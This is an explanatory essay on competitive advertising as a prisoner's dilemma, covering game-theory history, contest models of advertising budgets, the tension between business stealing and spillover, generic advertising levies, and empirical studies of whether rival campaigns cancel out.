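# Advertising Arms Races as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the Case for State Enforcement

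## What is a prisoner's dilemma, and how does advertising fit it?

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Economists use it to explain how firms that understand their own interests can still reach an outcome none of them wants. Competitive advertising is a stock case. Two rivals each pay for a campaign to win the other's customers, the campaigns offset each other, and both firms have spent money only to keep the customers they already had. The usual example of a government ending such a contest is the US ban on cigarette advertising on radio and television, which took effect in 1971.

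### The prisoners

The game takes its name from a story about two suspects. Steven Kuhn's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tells it with two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, held in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on firearms charges, with token sentences. Each must decide without knowing the other's choice.

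If Cinque stays silent, Tanya goes free by confessing and serves a token sentence by staying silent, so she should confess. If Cinque confesses, she gets early parole by confessing and a long sentence by staying silent, so again she should confess. The same reasoning applies to Cinque, so both confess and spend more time in prison than if both had stayed silent.

Game theorists call silence "cooperating" (with the other prisoner, that is, and not with the police) and confession "defecting". They label the four possible payoffs with letters:

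| Payoff | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| T, the temptation | a player who defects alone |
| R, the reward | each player, when both cooperate |
| P, the punishment | each player, when both defect |
| S, the sucker's payoff | a player who cooperates alone |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Because T is greater than R, a player does better by defecting when the other cooperates. Because P is greater than S, a player also does better by defecting when the other defects. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose. But because R is greater than P, the players would all do better if they all cooperated than if they all defected.

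Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The term is named after the mathematician John Nash. If both prisoners have confessed, neither does better by withdrawing their confession while the other's stands. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either prisoner could go free by confessing. Kuhn points out that the argument only requires players to know their own payoffs, so Tanya does not have to guess whether Cinque is loyal or clever, or what he thinks of her.

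The game is slightly older than the story of the prisoners. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. To find out whether real people would settle on what game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. Alchian and Williams often cooperated. Nash commented on a draft of the report that this did not show what would be rational in a single round, because a hundred rounds make a different game. Flood later described six experiments and analyses of this general kind in *Some Experimental Games* (1958), and proposed ways of extending the theory to fit how people really play and bargain.

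Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, came up with the prison story to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford in May 1950. Most accounts also credit him with the name, probably wrongly. The economist Eric Rasmusen (2005), who got the handout for the talk from Tucker himself, gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". The earliest printed use of "prisoner's dilemma" that Kuhn reports is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

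### Two firms and a market of 100

Now replace the prisoners with two firms that sell rival brands of the same product. Between them they earn a margin of 100, meaning the money left over from sales after the cost of making and delivering the goods. If neither firm advertises, they split it evenly. A campaign costs 20. A firm that advertises while its rival stays silent takes 80 of the 100. If both advertise, neither gains any ground and the split stays even. To cooperate, here, is to hold advertising down, and to defect is to advertise in order to win the rival's customers. Profits after advertising look like this:

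| | Firm B holds back | Firm B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| Firm A advertises | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

If B holds back, A earns 50 by holding back too, or 80 − 20 = 60 by advertising. If B advertises, A earns 20 by holding back, or 50 − 20 = 30 by advertising. Either way, A earns 10 more by advertising. B faces the same payoffs, so both advertise and each earns 30, although each would have earned 50 if neither had advertised. The payoffs T = 60, R = 50, P = 30 and S = 20 satisfy the required order T > R > P > S.

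Each campaign in this example costs the advertiser 20 and moves 30 of margin to it from the rival, whether or not the rival is also advertising. The advertiser ends up 10 richer and the rival 30 poorer, so together they lose 20, the cost of the campaign. Economists call the part of a firm's gain from advertising that it takes from its rivals "business stealing", and here that is the whole gain. When both firms advertise, each gains 10 from its own campaign and loses 30 to the other's, so its profit falls from 50 to 30.

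A firm can have sound evidence that its advertising is worth the money and still earn less profit than it would if neither firm advertised, which is easy to miss from inside the firm. A manager who cancelled the campaign while the rival continued would see profit fall from 30 to 20, and would be right to reinstate it.

Kuhn gives an everyday version of the game that fits these numbers. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would like two caps most of all. Each can keep their cap or give it away. Keeping is better for each of them whatever the other does, yet both would be happier if they swapped. A firm that holds back its advertising is like Bill giving away his cap, because it gives up 10 and its rival gains 30. If both firms hold back, each is 20 better off, but if only one does, it loses 10.

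The joint optimum, the level of advertising that gives the firms the highest total profit, is zero in this case. The firms earn 100 in total with no campaigns, 80 with one, and 60 with two. If they took turns advertising in alternate years, each would average 40 a year, less than the 50 it would earn if neither advertised.

The firms do not have to be the same size because, as Kuhn observes, the argument only compares each player's payoffs with that player's other payoffs. Suppose one firm starts with 70 of the margin and the other with 30, and a campaign still moves 30. The larger firm then earns 80 if it advertises alone, 70 if neither firm advertises, 50 if both do and 40 if only its rival does. The corresponding payoffs for the smaller firm are 40, 30, 10 and 0. Both firms' payoffs are in the order a prisoner's dilemma requires, so both advertise, and the smaller firm loses two thirds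 of the profit it would earn if neither did.

Firms in the example choose only whether to advertise, but real firms choose how much. When budgets can vary, there is usually no one budget that is best against everything the rival might spend, so strictly speaking there is no dominant strategy. The game can still be a prisoner's dilemma in a looser sense. Kuhn distinguishes a dominance prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the table, from an equilibrium prisoner's dilemma, in which no choice is best in all circumstances but the game still has a single equilibrium that every player likes less than the cooperative outcome. The contest model, in which each firm's share of the market equals its share of total advertising, is of the second type. Economists often mean this type when they call advertising a prisoner's dilemma.

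### What the example assumes

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that total demand is fixed, so the firms share 100 whether neither, one or both advertise. Detergent is a common example, since commercials presumably don't lead households to wash many more clothes. Firms can still spend a lot on advertising. The economist Kyle Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, quotes a trade-press figure of $1.69 billion for Procter & Gamble's spending on detergent and cosmetics advertising in 2001.

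The other assumption is that rival campaigns cancel out, so that equal spending leaves market shares where they were.

The game can stop being a prisoner's dilemma if advertising enlarges the market or if one firm advertises better than the other. Suppose that two campaigns together bring in enough new buyers to raise the total margin from 100 to 150. Each firm then earns 75 − 20 = 55, which is more than the 50 it would earn if both held back. (The break-even total is 140.) Or suppose that the total stays at 100 but A's campaigns are better, so that A takes 75 even when both firms advertise. A then earns 55, compared with 50 if both held back, so it has no reason to want a truce. B would earn 5 by advertising and 20 by holding back, so it holds back. B does badly, but this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because A is better off than if neither firm advertised.

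Combative advertising moves customers between brands without adding to total demand, while market-expanding advertising raises total demand for the product. Most real campaigns presumably do some of each. Bagwell describes how Edward Chamberlin, who built advertising into economic theory in 1933, treated it as a way for a firm to expand its own market, weighing the extra sales at each price against the extra selling cost. But a firm's own sales rise in the same way whether the new buyers are new to the product or have come from a competitor. Telling the two apart requires figures for the whole industry, and no single firm has much reason to care where its new buyers came from.

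### The same waste, before the game had a name

Howard Raiffa, who became interested in the game at about the same time as Flood and Dresher, later remarked that "economists probably knew for a long time before 1950" that dominant strategies can leave everyone worse off. Economists did know this about advertising, though not for very long. Bagwell found that the major economists of the nineteenth century and earlier had paid little or no attention to advertising. Their main model was perfect competition, in which a small seller gains nothing by advertising because it can already sell as much as it likes at the going price. Buyers in that model also already know what they want and what is on offer. Large-scale brand advertising was also fairly new, having grown up with railways, the telegraph and mass production, which gave manufacturers a reason to build national demand.

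In *Industry and Trade* (1919), Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of his generation, distinguished constructive advertising from combative advertising. Timothy Taylor reprints several of the passages on his blog, the Conversable Economist. Constructive advertising gives buyers something they can use, such as the knowledge that a product exists, where to find it and what it does. Marshall also counted physical things, such as a good shopfront and lifts for customers, if the expense would be appropriate "even if the business were not in strong rivalry with others". Combative advertising mostly repeats a name, and he thought it worked through habit, because people lean towards what is familiar. Some retail trades were spending lavishly on competitive advertisements, and he wrote that most of these "waste much of their force in neutralizing the force of rivals". He added that rivalry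 could push even useful spending too far, and that the public would eventually pay for the excess in higher charges.

Marshall's constructive advertising need not expand the market. A notice that tells people where a shop is may be useful to them and yet only draw them away from another shop.

His successor at Cambridge, Arthur Pigou, developed the remark into an argument in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. Part II, Chapter IX distinguishes an investment's private net product, which is what it returns to the investor, from its social net product, which is what it returns to everybody. Self-interested investors follow the private return, so Pigou thought the state may have grounds to interfere when the two differ. Most of his examples are now standard, such as factory smoke and the lighthouse whose light ships can use without paying, and they include competitive advertising.

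Pigou argued that such advertising needs a market with a few sellers, each large enough to matter. (He called this "monopolistic competition"; most economists would now say oligopoly.) It also needs goods whose quality buyers cannot easily check, so there is little room for it with salt, lumber and grain, but plenty with goods sold in small, distinctive packets. He wrote that it yields a good private return so far as it "retains, or gains" the investor a place in the sun, and he compared it with spending on national armaments. The two verbs match the two columns of the firms' table. A campaign gains ground when the rival does not advertise (60 instead of 50) and retains ground when the rival does (30 instead of 20).

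Pigou then considered three effects the spending might have on society. The rivals might exhaust each other and form an alliance, leaving a monopoly, and he drew no general conclusion about that case. The campaigns might instead "simply neutralise one another", leaving the industry where it would have been had nobody spent anything. As evidence, he cited a memorandum that a Mr. Butterworth submitted to a Board of Trade conference on the railways in 1908. It described well-paid officials of rival companies who spent much of their time "scheming how to secure traffic for their own line" when they could have been running the railway better. Finally, one firm's goods might displace the same quantity of equivalent goods from another firm. If both firms produce at the same cost, it makes no difference to the public which one wins, and society gains nothing from the spending. Pigou suspected that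 matters were often worse because inefficient firms have the stronger motive to advertise. A special package makes it harder for a shopper to notice that a competitor offers more for the same price.

Pigou asked whether the community gets anything for the money spent on advertising, whereas the prisoner's dilemma is about whether the firms do. Buyers appear in the two-firm table only as the source of the 100. The answer to both questions is no when campaigns cancel out and tell buyers nothing useful, since the firms are then 40 poorer and nobody is richer in any way that Pigou would count. The answers differ if the advertising informs people, or if firms that stop advertising find it easier to raise their prices.

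He proposed three remedies. Competitors could agree not to advertise, as barristers, doctors and members of the London Stock Exchange already did. Failing that, the state could tax or prohibit competitive advertisements, but only "if these could be distinguished from advertisements which are not strictly competitive", and he offered no method for telling them apart. The waste would also disappear if the market no longer consisted of a few large rivals. He cited an estimate that advertising cost £80 million a year in the United Kingdom and £600 million worldwide. He declined to guess what proportion was strictly competitive, though he thought it "plain" that a considerable part was.

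## Why does spending escalate, and when does the trap disappear?

When firms choose how much to advertise, not just whether to, each firm's best budget depends on what its rival spends. Game theorists were working on this problem by the 1950s. In *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (1958), Friedman, who worked for M&M's Candies, described several models for dividing a firm's advertising budget among regions and media.

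### The contest model

In the simplest model of advertising budgets, the contest model, a firm that pays for 60% of the advertising makes 60% of the sales. In 1976, Bell and colleagues set out the assumptions under which market shares take this form, as *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes. The economist Gordon Tullock used the same formula for lobbying, where rivals spend money to win a political favour, and others have since applied it to lawsuits, wars and elections.

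Call the total margin V, the firm's own budget a and its rival's budget b. The firm's profit is

V × a/(a + b) − a.

Spending another 1 on advertising raises the firm's share by b/(a + b)², and that extra share is worth V × b/(a + b)². The firm should add to its budget while this is more than 1 and cut it when it is less, so its best budget satisfies

V × b/(a + b)² = 1, which gives a = √(Vb) − b.

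In equilibrium each budget is the best reply to the other. If the firms are identical, a = b, and the condition reduces to a = V/4. With n identical firms, each firm's rivals spend (n − 1)a between them and total advertising is na, so the same condition gives

a = V(n − 1)/n².

Corchón proves in *The theory of contests* that a contest of this kind among identical firms has exactly one equilibrium, in which they all spend the same amount. The numbers below are for V = 100.

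| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Profit of each | Profit of each with no advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Two firms together spend half the margin on advertising, and four spend three quarters of it. As the number of firms grows, each spends less but the total rises, because a firm with a small share has few customers to lose and many to win from rivals.

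The trap can arise even when one firm starts with an advantage. Suppose buyers prefer one firm, so that with equal advertising (or none) it gets 70% of the market and its rival gets 30%. Corchón's formulas for the two-firm case then give a budget of 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21 for each firm. Because the budgets are equal, the split stays at 70 to 30, but profits fall from 70 and 30 to 49 and 9.

### Escalation, one reply at a time

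Firms can reach the equilibrium budget of 25 by reacting to each other, without calculating it in advance. Suppose neither of two firms has been advertising, and one of them spends 1. Because it does all the advertising, in the model it makes all the sales and nets 99. Its rival's best reply is √(100 × 1) − 1 = 9, which wins 90% of the market and nets 81. The first firm then does best to spend 21, which nets 49, and the rival responds with 24.8, which nets 29. The next reply is approximately 25, and spending settles there, with each firm earning 25. Each reply is the most profitable one available, but it earns less than the move before it.

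A firm's best reply never exceeds 25, which is its best reply to a rival budget of 25. The best reply to 36 is 24, to 64 it is 16, and to 100 it is nothing. A firm could therefore shrink its rival's campaign by committing to a very large one, but this would lower its own profit. If one firm moves first and the other then makes its best reply, the leader's profit from spending a is 10√a − a, which is highest at a = 25. *Optimal Sequential Contests* reports the same result for two-firm contests in general. It also finds that with more than two firms, moving in turn increases total spending, and a small number of firms is then enough to use up almost the whole prize.

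A firm's best budget is 9 if its rival spends 1 and 21 if its rival spends 9, so the contest has no dominant strategy and is a prisoner's dilemma only in Kuhn's looser sense. It becomes a strict prisoner's dilemma if the firms can choose only between budgets of 0 and 25. A firm then earns 75 if it alone advertises, 50 if neither does, 25 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so advertising earns it 25 more whatever its rival does. The same dilemma arises in a partial truce, where the firms choose between 12.5 and 25. Both earn 37.5 at the lower budget, but a firm that goes back to 25 earns 41.7 and leaves the other with 20.8.

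### Is it a stag hunt instead?

Some writers conclude from the missing dominant strategy that advertising is a different game. In *Villager's dilemma*, Beihang He (2009) repeats the argument that American cigarette advertising, when it was legal on all media, was "not a prisoner's dilemma" but a stag hunt. On this argument, there was no dominant strategy because how much one firm should spend depended on what the other spent.

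In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each does best by matching the other's choice, so hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria, and the hunters only need enough trust to pick the better one. If cigarette advertising had been a stag hunt, a believable announcement by each company that it would stop might have been enough to end it without a law.

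The inference fails because a game without a dominant strategy can still have only one equilibrium, as the contest does. According to the passage He repeats, Firm A could gain greatly by advertising if Firm B did not. This rules out a stag hunt, in which a player whose partner cooperates does best to cooperate too.

Corchón proves that the contest has no equilibrium in which nobody advertises, because any firm could then take the whole market with a tiny budget. Firms may still advertise without the model's absurd assumption that the first penny of advertising moves half the market. If each firm already has visibility from its shops and packaging worth 5 units of advertising, and market shares depend on visibility and advertising combined, each firm spends 20 in the only equilibrium. If the free visibility is worth 25 or more, the only equilibrium is for neither firm to advertise. Because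 there is only one equilibrium in each case, whether the firms advertise does not depend on whether they trust each other.

When two identical firms share a market of fixed size and each chooses only whether to advertise, a campaign adds the same amount to a firm's margin whether or not its rival advertises. It is therefore worth running in both situations or in neither. The game cannot become a stag hunt, in which a campaign is worth running only if the rival runs one too, unless something else changes, such as the size of the market.

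### When advertising enlarges the market

Now let total margin grow with total advertising A, at a diminishing rate:

V(A) = 100 + 10√A.

With no advertising the market is worth 100, as before. Spending 25 in total raises it to 150, and spending 100 raises it to 200. If total spending is A, the firms together earn 100 + 10√A − A, which is highest when A = 25. At this joint optimum, their total profit is 125. Advertising is no longer pure waste, so firms that could act as one would do some of it.

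Two rival firms do far more. Each still gets the share of the market that matches its share of advertising, and its best budget now takes account of the growth as well. When the budgets are equal, the condition for each to be best is

V(A)/(2A) + V′(A)/2 = 1,

where V′(A) is the extra margin from another 1 of advertising. Putting in the formula for V gives 2A − 15√A − 100 = 0, so √A is about 11.75 and A is about 138.

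| | Total advertising | Total margin | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Joint optimum | 25 | 150 | 125 |
| Two-firm race | 138 | 218 | 79 |

The race more than doubles the size of the market but leaves the firms poorer than if they had never advertised. A cap of 12.5 on each firm would maximize their combined profit. Both would spend up to the cap, since at that level another 1 of advertising still brings a firm 3.5 of margin. The cap doesn't have to be set precisely to be more profitable than a ban in this market. Total profit is above the 100 earned under a ban for any total budget between 0 and 100, so even a cap of 40 per firm would leave the industry better off.

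Whether the firms do better under a ban or in the race depends on how much advertising enlarges the market. If k replaces the 10 in the formula, the firms earn a total profit of 100 either way when k is about 14, and they do better in the race when k is higher. At k = 20, they spend a total of 317 in the race and earn 139, whereas at the joint optimum they would spend 100 and earn 200. The trap has then disappeared in the sense that the firms would no longer welcome a ban, but it persists because they would all still gain if they all spent less.

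### Business stealing against spillover

Whether firms overspend depends on how one firm's advertising affects its rivals. In the contest, one more unit of advertising by a firm shrinks its rivals' share of the market, which costs them V/A for every unit of share they hold. It also enlarges the market, which gives them V′ for every unit of share. The loss is called business stealing and the gain is called spillover, and the firm ignores both when it decides how much to spend. Firms therefore spend more than the joint optimum when business stealing is larger, and less when spillover is larger.

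With the growth formula above, stealing always outweighs growth. At the joint optimum, V/A is 6 and V′ is 1, partly because 100 of the margin exists without any advertising and the firms compete for it, and partly because shares in the contest model respond so strongly to spending. Finding when growth outweighs stealing requires varying the strength of that response too.

Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, works with a model that allows this. Prices are fixed and N identical firms compete through advertising. A number e measures how strongly market shares respond to differences in advertising, with e = 1 corresponding to the contest model. Another number, a, measures how strongly total demand responds: if every firm raises its advertising by 1%, total demand rises by about a%. (This a has nothing to do with the budget a used above.) In equilibrium, each firm spends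 the following fraction of its margin on advertising:

a/N + e(N − 1)/N.

This is a weighted average of the two responses. If the firms coordinated, they would spend the fraction a, because competing for market share gains them nothing as a group. Competing firms therefore overspend exactly when e is greater than a, meaning that advertising is better at moving customers between brands than at creating new ones.

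When e = 1 and a = 0.2, the firms ought to spend 20% of their margin, but two rivals spend 60% and ten spend 92%. When e = 0.1 and a = 0.3, they ought to spend 30%, but two rivals spend 20% and ten spend 12%. In both cases, adding competitors moves spending further from the right level, but in the second case the firms advertise too little.

When total demand is fixed, a is zero and the firms spend the fraction e(N − 1)/N of the prize. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives an equivalent result for contests in which each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If doubling a campaign's pull takes four times the money, e is 0.5, and the firms never spend more than half the prize, however many join. Saturated audiences would make extra pull more expensive in this way. The contest model's result that ten firms spend 90% of the prize therefore depends on shares responding one for one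 to spending.

### The dilemma in reverse

If advertising had no effect on market shares, two firms would split the market equally, and its value would still grow by 10√A, where A is their combined advertising. Each firm pays the full cost of its own advertising but gets half of the extra margin, so it stops when half of V′ equals 1, which happens at A = 6.25. The joint optimum is A = 25, and total profit is 118.75 instead of 125. If its rival spent 12.5, half the joint optimum, a firm would earn 67.7 by spending nothing and only 62.5 by matching the rival.

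The loss is small with two firms and grows with the number of firms. With n firms, total advertising is 25/n², so ten firms spend 0.25 in total and hardly anyone hears of the product. Each firm earns about 10.5 when it could have earned 12.5.

Farming comes close to this case. One farmer's milk or beef is much like another's, so an advertisement for beef helps every cattle producer in the country and moves almost no customers from one ranch to the next. Farmers in the United States have asked the government to make them all pay for such advertising. Under the Beef Promotion and Research Act of 1985, which producers endorsed in a 1988 referendum, sellers of cattle owe a levy of $1 a head, which has funded campaigns such as "Beef. It's What's for Dinner". Similar levies cover milk, pork and eggs. Economists call this generic advertising, because it promotes the product and not a brand. As with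 cigarettes, no individual producer will do what suits the group, so the state enforces cooperation, in this case by compelling advertising instead of forbidding it.

Producers with a brand see generic advertising differently. United Foods, a mushroom grower, refused to pay a federal levy for generic mushroom advertising because it wanted to tell buyers that its own mushrooms were better. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the levy violated the company's freedom of speech. (The Court upheld the beef levy four years later because the beef advertisements were the government's own speech.) For such a firm, e is not close to zero, and the levy pays for advertising that helps the competitors it hopes to beat.

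Mantovani and Mion (2002), in *Advertising and endogenous exit in a differentiated duopoly*, modeled stealing and spillover together and found both dilemmas. Two firms first decide whether to pay for a campaign and then compete on price. A campaign enlarges the market for both firms, as they think Sony's advertising did for DVDs, and also takes sales from the rival. The table gives profits calculated from their formulas for three markets, scaled so that a campaign costs 100.

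| Market | Neither advertises | Advertises alone | Silent while rival advertises | Both advertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established product, mostly stealing | 139 | 256 | 57 | 93 |
| New product, mostly spillover | 2 | −23 | 67 | 44 |
| New product, stronger growth, almost no stealing | 2 | −1 | 97 | 100 |

(In their notation b and c are 1 throughout, and a, γ and α are 2.5, 0.3 and 2 in the top row, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.1 in the middle row, and 0.3, 1.8 and 0.01 in the bottom row.)

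For the established product, both firms advertise and each earns 93, but each would earn 139 if neither did. For the new product, where the benefits of advertising mostly spill over to the rival, each firm leaves the other to explain the product. Neither advertises and each earns 2, but each would earn 44 if both did.

The bottom row is a real stag hunt, in which each firm does best by matching the other's choice to advertise or not. Mantovani and Mion prove that whenever their model has both equilibria, the firms prefer the one in which they both advertise. Their result therefore doesn't support the idea that cigarette companies needed only a little trust to stop advertising. They also find a region where the firms play chicken, so that one advertises and the other does not. If advertising steals enough customers, the firm that doesn't advertise goes out of business.

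More recent theory covers the cases in between. Schmeiser (2016), in *Spillovers in Attribute Advertising*, models firms that advertise a feature their rivals' products share. The more one firm's advertising helps the others, the less they all advertise, and their profits can rise or fall. That fits the condition above, since some spillover should help firms that were overspending and hurt firms that were not. Hattori and Tanaka (2019), in *Advertising in an oligopoly with differentiated goods*, find that with spillover a cartel may advertise more than competing firms do. Determining whether an industry is in the trap therefore requires measuring its spillovers, and economists who have tried get different answers for different products.

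### Unequal rivals and lasting campaigns

So far the rivals have earned the same margin on each sale. If their margins differ, the firm with the higher margin may gain from the contest. Suppose firm A earns three times as much per customer as firm B, so the whole market would be worth 300 to A and 100 to B. With no advertising, they split the customers equally and earn 150 and 50. In the contest, A spends 56, B spends 19, and A gets three quarters of the customers. A's profit rises to 169 and B's falls to 6. Corchón calculates that, in general, the stronger firm gains from a two-firm contest when the market is worth more than about 2.4 times as much to it as to its rival. Below that ratio, both firms lose.

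Even identical firms can end up advertising at very different levels. In *A Mathematical Model for the Origin of Name Brands and Generics* (Johnson, Redlich and Abrams, 2021), a firm's demand rises if it advertises more than the average firm and falls if it advertises less, up to a limit in each direction. When advertising is cheap relative to what it can gain, the firms split into heavy advertisers and firms that advertise as little as possible, with none in between. When it is too expensive, no firm advertises. Johnson and colleagues compared the model with the prices in 64 million purchases by American households and found a good qualitative match. This is only indirect evidence about advertising, because the data record prices and not advertising budgets.

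The contest model also assumes that advertising works at once and has no lasting effect, but most advertisers believe otherwise. *Advertising dynamics and competitive advantage* (Doraszelski and Markovich, 2007) quotes Edwin Artzt, then head of Procter & Gamble, who said that advertising, like exercise, is easy to put off because there is "no immediate penalty". Economists model these lasting effects by treating goodwill as a stock that grows with advertising and shrinks as consumers forget.

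Suppose that market shares in the two-firm contest depend on each firm's stock of goodwill, that half of the stock fades every year, and, for simplicity, that the firms care about future years as much as this one. In the steady state each firm holds a stock of 50 and spends 25 a year to replace what fades, as much as before. Without carry-over, a firm that skips a year of spending loses all its customers and earns nothing. With carry-over, it keeps a third of the market and earns 33, which is 8 more than usual. But the following year it must spend 37.5 to rebuild its stock and earns only 12.5, so over the two years it makes 46 instead of 50.

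Artzt's remark describes this well, and it implies that what a firm learns from stopping its advertising depends on how long it waits. If it looks at its profits after a year, it will conclude that the advertising was useless, but if it waits longer, it will conclude that the advertising was necessary. Both conclusions fit the firm's own figures, but neither shows what would happen if its rival stopped as well.

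Lasting goodwill can also end the race by producing a winner. Doraszelski and Markovich model two initially identical firms that advertise, set prices and build up goodwill over many periods, with some luck involved. If the market is small or advertising is expensive, one firm becomes large and the other stays small because it gains too little from advertising. If the market is large or advertising is cheap, both become large and keep advertising. In a second version, where advertising makes people aware of a product instead of making them like it more, fierce price competition leads both firms to advertise heavily while they are level. When one gets slightly ahead, the other gives up, and it stays small because any attempt to grow would set off a price war.

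### What a bigger market does

In the contest model, spending grows in proportion to the market, so if V doubles, every budget doubles. A larger market therefore does not make the race matter less. The economist John Sutton built a theory of industry structure around a stronger version of this point in a 1991 study, which Bagwell describes at length.

Sutton distinguishes two kinds of industry by their sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves. In some industries, the only sunk cost is that of getting started, such as building a plant of efficient size. That cost doesn't rise as the market grows, so a bigger market has room for more firms, and eventually even the largest has a tiny share. In others, a firm can win customers by spending more on advertising, a sunk cost Sutton calls endogenous because firms choose how large it is. As these markets grow, firms spend more, and at least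 one keeps a substantial share however big the market gets.

Suppose a firm that outspends every rival threefold is sure of a gross profit of at least 20% of total market sales. Let m be the largest market share any firm holds. The biggest spender can spend at most a fraction m of total sales without making a loss. A challenger could therefore outspend it threefold with at most 3m and keep at least 0.2 − 3m. If this were more than m, the most any firm in the market can be earning, the challenge would be worthwhile and the market would not be in equilibrium. So 0.2 − 3m can be no greater than m, which means m must be at least 5%, whatever the size of the market.

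Sutton checked this against twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Where products were uniform and firms hardly advertised, concentration fell as markets grew, and in the largest markets (relative to the cost of setting up) the four biggest firms sometimes had less than 5% of sales between them. Where firms advertised heavily, the four biggest never had less than 25%. In frozen food, he found that a wave of new firms broke up the market, the leaders responded by raising their advertising, and the market consolidated again. Symeonidis later found the same contrast between the two kinds of industry in British manufacturing, and Bagwell cites other supportive studies. But Bagwell also notes that the theory treats advertising as a lasting investment, made before firms compete on price, while many studies find that its effect on sales is brief. He adds that the prediction may still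 hold if market shares are sensitive enough to spending.

Under Schmalensee's formula, with fixed demand and e = 1.5, three firms would spend their entire margin on advertising. If firms have any other fixed costs, the market has room for at most two, however large it is.

In the contest model (e = 1), the number of firms does grow with the market, but more slowly. Suppose each firm has fixed costs of 4 a year. A market worth 100 supports five firms, each earning 100/5² = 4 after advertising, which just covers its fixed costs. A market worth 400 supports ten. Without advertising, the two markets would support 25 and 100 firms. Entry complicates the firms' case for a truce. If the five firms stopped advertising together, each would earn 20 instead of 4 before fixed costs, but only until new firms entered, since the market would have room for twenty more.

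## Do rival campaigns really cancel out?

The standard example depends on three assumptions about real markets: that advertising moves customers between brands without enlarging the market, that rivals respond to each other's campaigns, and that each firm spends no more than is profitable, given what its rivals spend. Economists have tested these assumptions separately, and one can be false while the others are true. For instance, firms might ignore each other's campaigns and still spend too much because they overestimate how well their own campaigns work.

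Most of the results are elasticities. If a brand's advertising elasticity is 0.1, then 1% more advertising raises its sales by 0.1%. The rival elasticity measures how rivals' advertising affects the brand's sales. It is negative if their advertising takes customers from the brand and positive if it brings the brand customers. Campaigns cancel out completely when a brand's own elasticity and its rival elasticity are equal and opposite. In the contest model, for example, two firms with equal budgets each have an own elasticity of 0.5 and a rival elasticity of −0.5, so if both spend 1% more, neither sells any more.

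The effect of advertising on sales is hard to estimate because firms advertise most where and when they expect to sell most. An ice cream maker that advertises in July will see its sales rise with its advertising, even if the commercials have no effect.

### The older evidence

In 1942, Borden published case studies of American industries that treated demand for a brand separately from demand for the whole product. According to Bagwell, Borden found that advertising often had a strong effect on which brand people bought, but that wider social changes drove the trends in total demand, which advertising only reinforced.

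In a 1976 study, Lambin collected data, mostly from the 1960s, on the sales, prices, quality and advertising of 107 brands in 16 product classes and eight Western European countries. A brand's sales and market share rose with its own advertising and fell with its rivals'. Rivals also tended to advertise more after a brand raised its budget, and Lambin saw little sign that total demand grew. He concluded that the effects of a brand's own advertising and its rivals' tended to cancel out.

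Metwally reported the same pattern for leading brands in some Australian markets. Alemson described how it developed in the Australian cigarette industry, where new companies advertised to win market share and established ones advertised more to keep it. Cubbin and Domberger examined 42 consumer-goods industries and found that dominant firms in slow-growing markets often responded to newcomers with extra advertising. The standard example assumes fixed demand, so it should fit slow-growing markets best.

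Rivals that raise their budgets together may be responding to each other or to the same good season. Lambin used statistical methods meant to separate cause from effect and judged the risk of bias in his sample to be small. Many studies of the time did not take even that precaution.

The evidence on total demand was more mixed. Bagwell lists studies that linked industry advertising to higher industry sales of British cigarettes, American oranges and American cars, and others that found no such effect for British instant coffee. For American cigarettes, the standard example in this subject, one study found an effect on total demand and three did not.

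Roberts and Samuelson (1988), in *An Empirical Analysis of Dynamic, Nonprice Competition in an Oligopolistic Industry*, jointly estimated the costs, demand and advertising decisions of American cigarette makers from 1971 to 1982. They allowed advertising to change both market shares and the size of the market, and found that it mainly changed the size. A company affected its rivals' shares through the number of brands it sold, which suggests that companies competed for share more through new brands than through advertising. In the low-tar market, which was then new, one company's advertising helped all of them. Roberts and Samuelson also found that each company behaved as if advertising more now would lead its rivals to advertise less later, which is the opposite of an arms race.

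If these results are right, spillover outweighed business stealing, so the cigarette companies advertised too little for their common good. The results do not show what happened before 1971, because the period studied began when cigarette commercials left radio and television, and the companies were by then advertising in magazines and newspapers and on billboards. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that the cigarette market was fixed in size.

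Two later studies in Bagwell's survey show how much the answer depends on the product. Slade studied weekly data on four brands of saltine crackers in the grocery stores of a small town. Each brand's advertising took sales from the others but also raised total cracker sales. Kadiyali studied photographic film in the 1980s, after Fuji entered a US market that Kodak had almost to itself. Advertising by either company enlarged the market for both.

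### Do rivals answer each other?

Rivals usually do nothing when a competitor launches a campaign, according to *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks* (2005), which covers more than 400 consumer product categories over four years. Those that do react mostly meet advertising with advertising and price cuts with price cuts. Neither kind of reaction has many long-run effects. Doing nothing is often sound, and firms that retaliate often choose an ineffective response, which the paper calls "spoiled arms".

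This is compatible with Lambin's finding that rivals tended on average to raise their budgets, because a few strong responses still give a positive average when many campaigns get no response. But it weakens the idea that managers match each other campaign for campaign.

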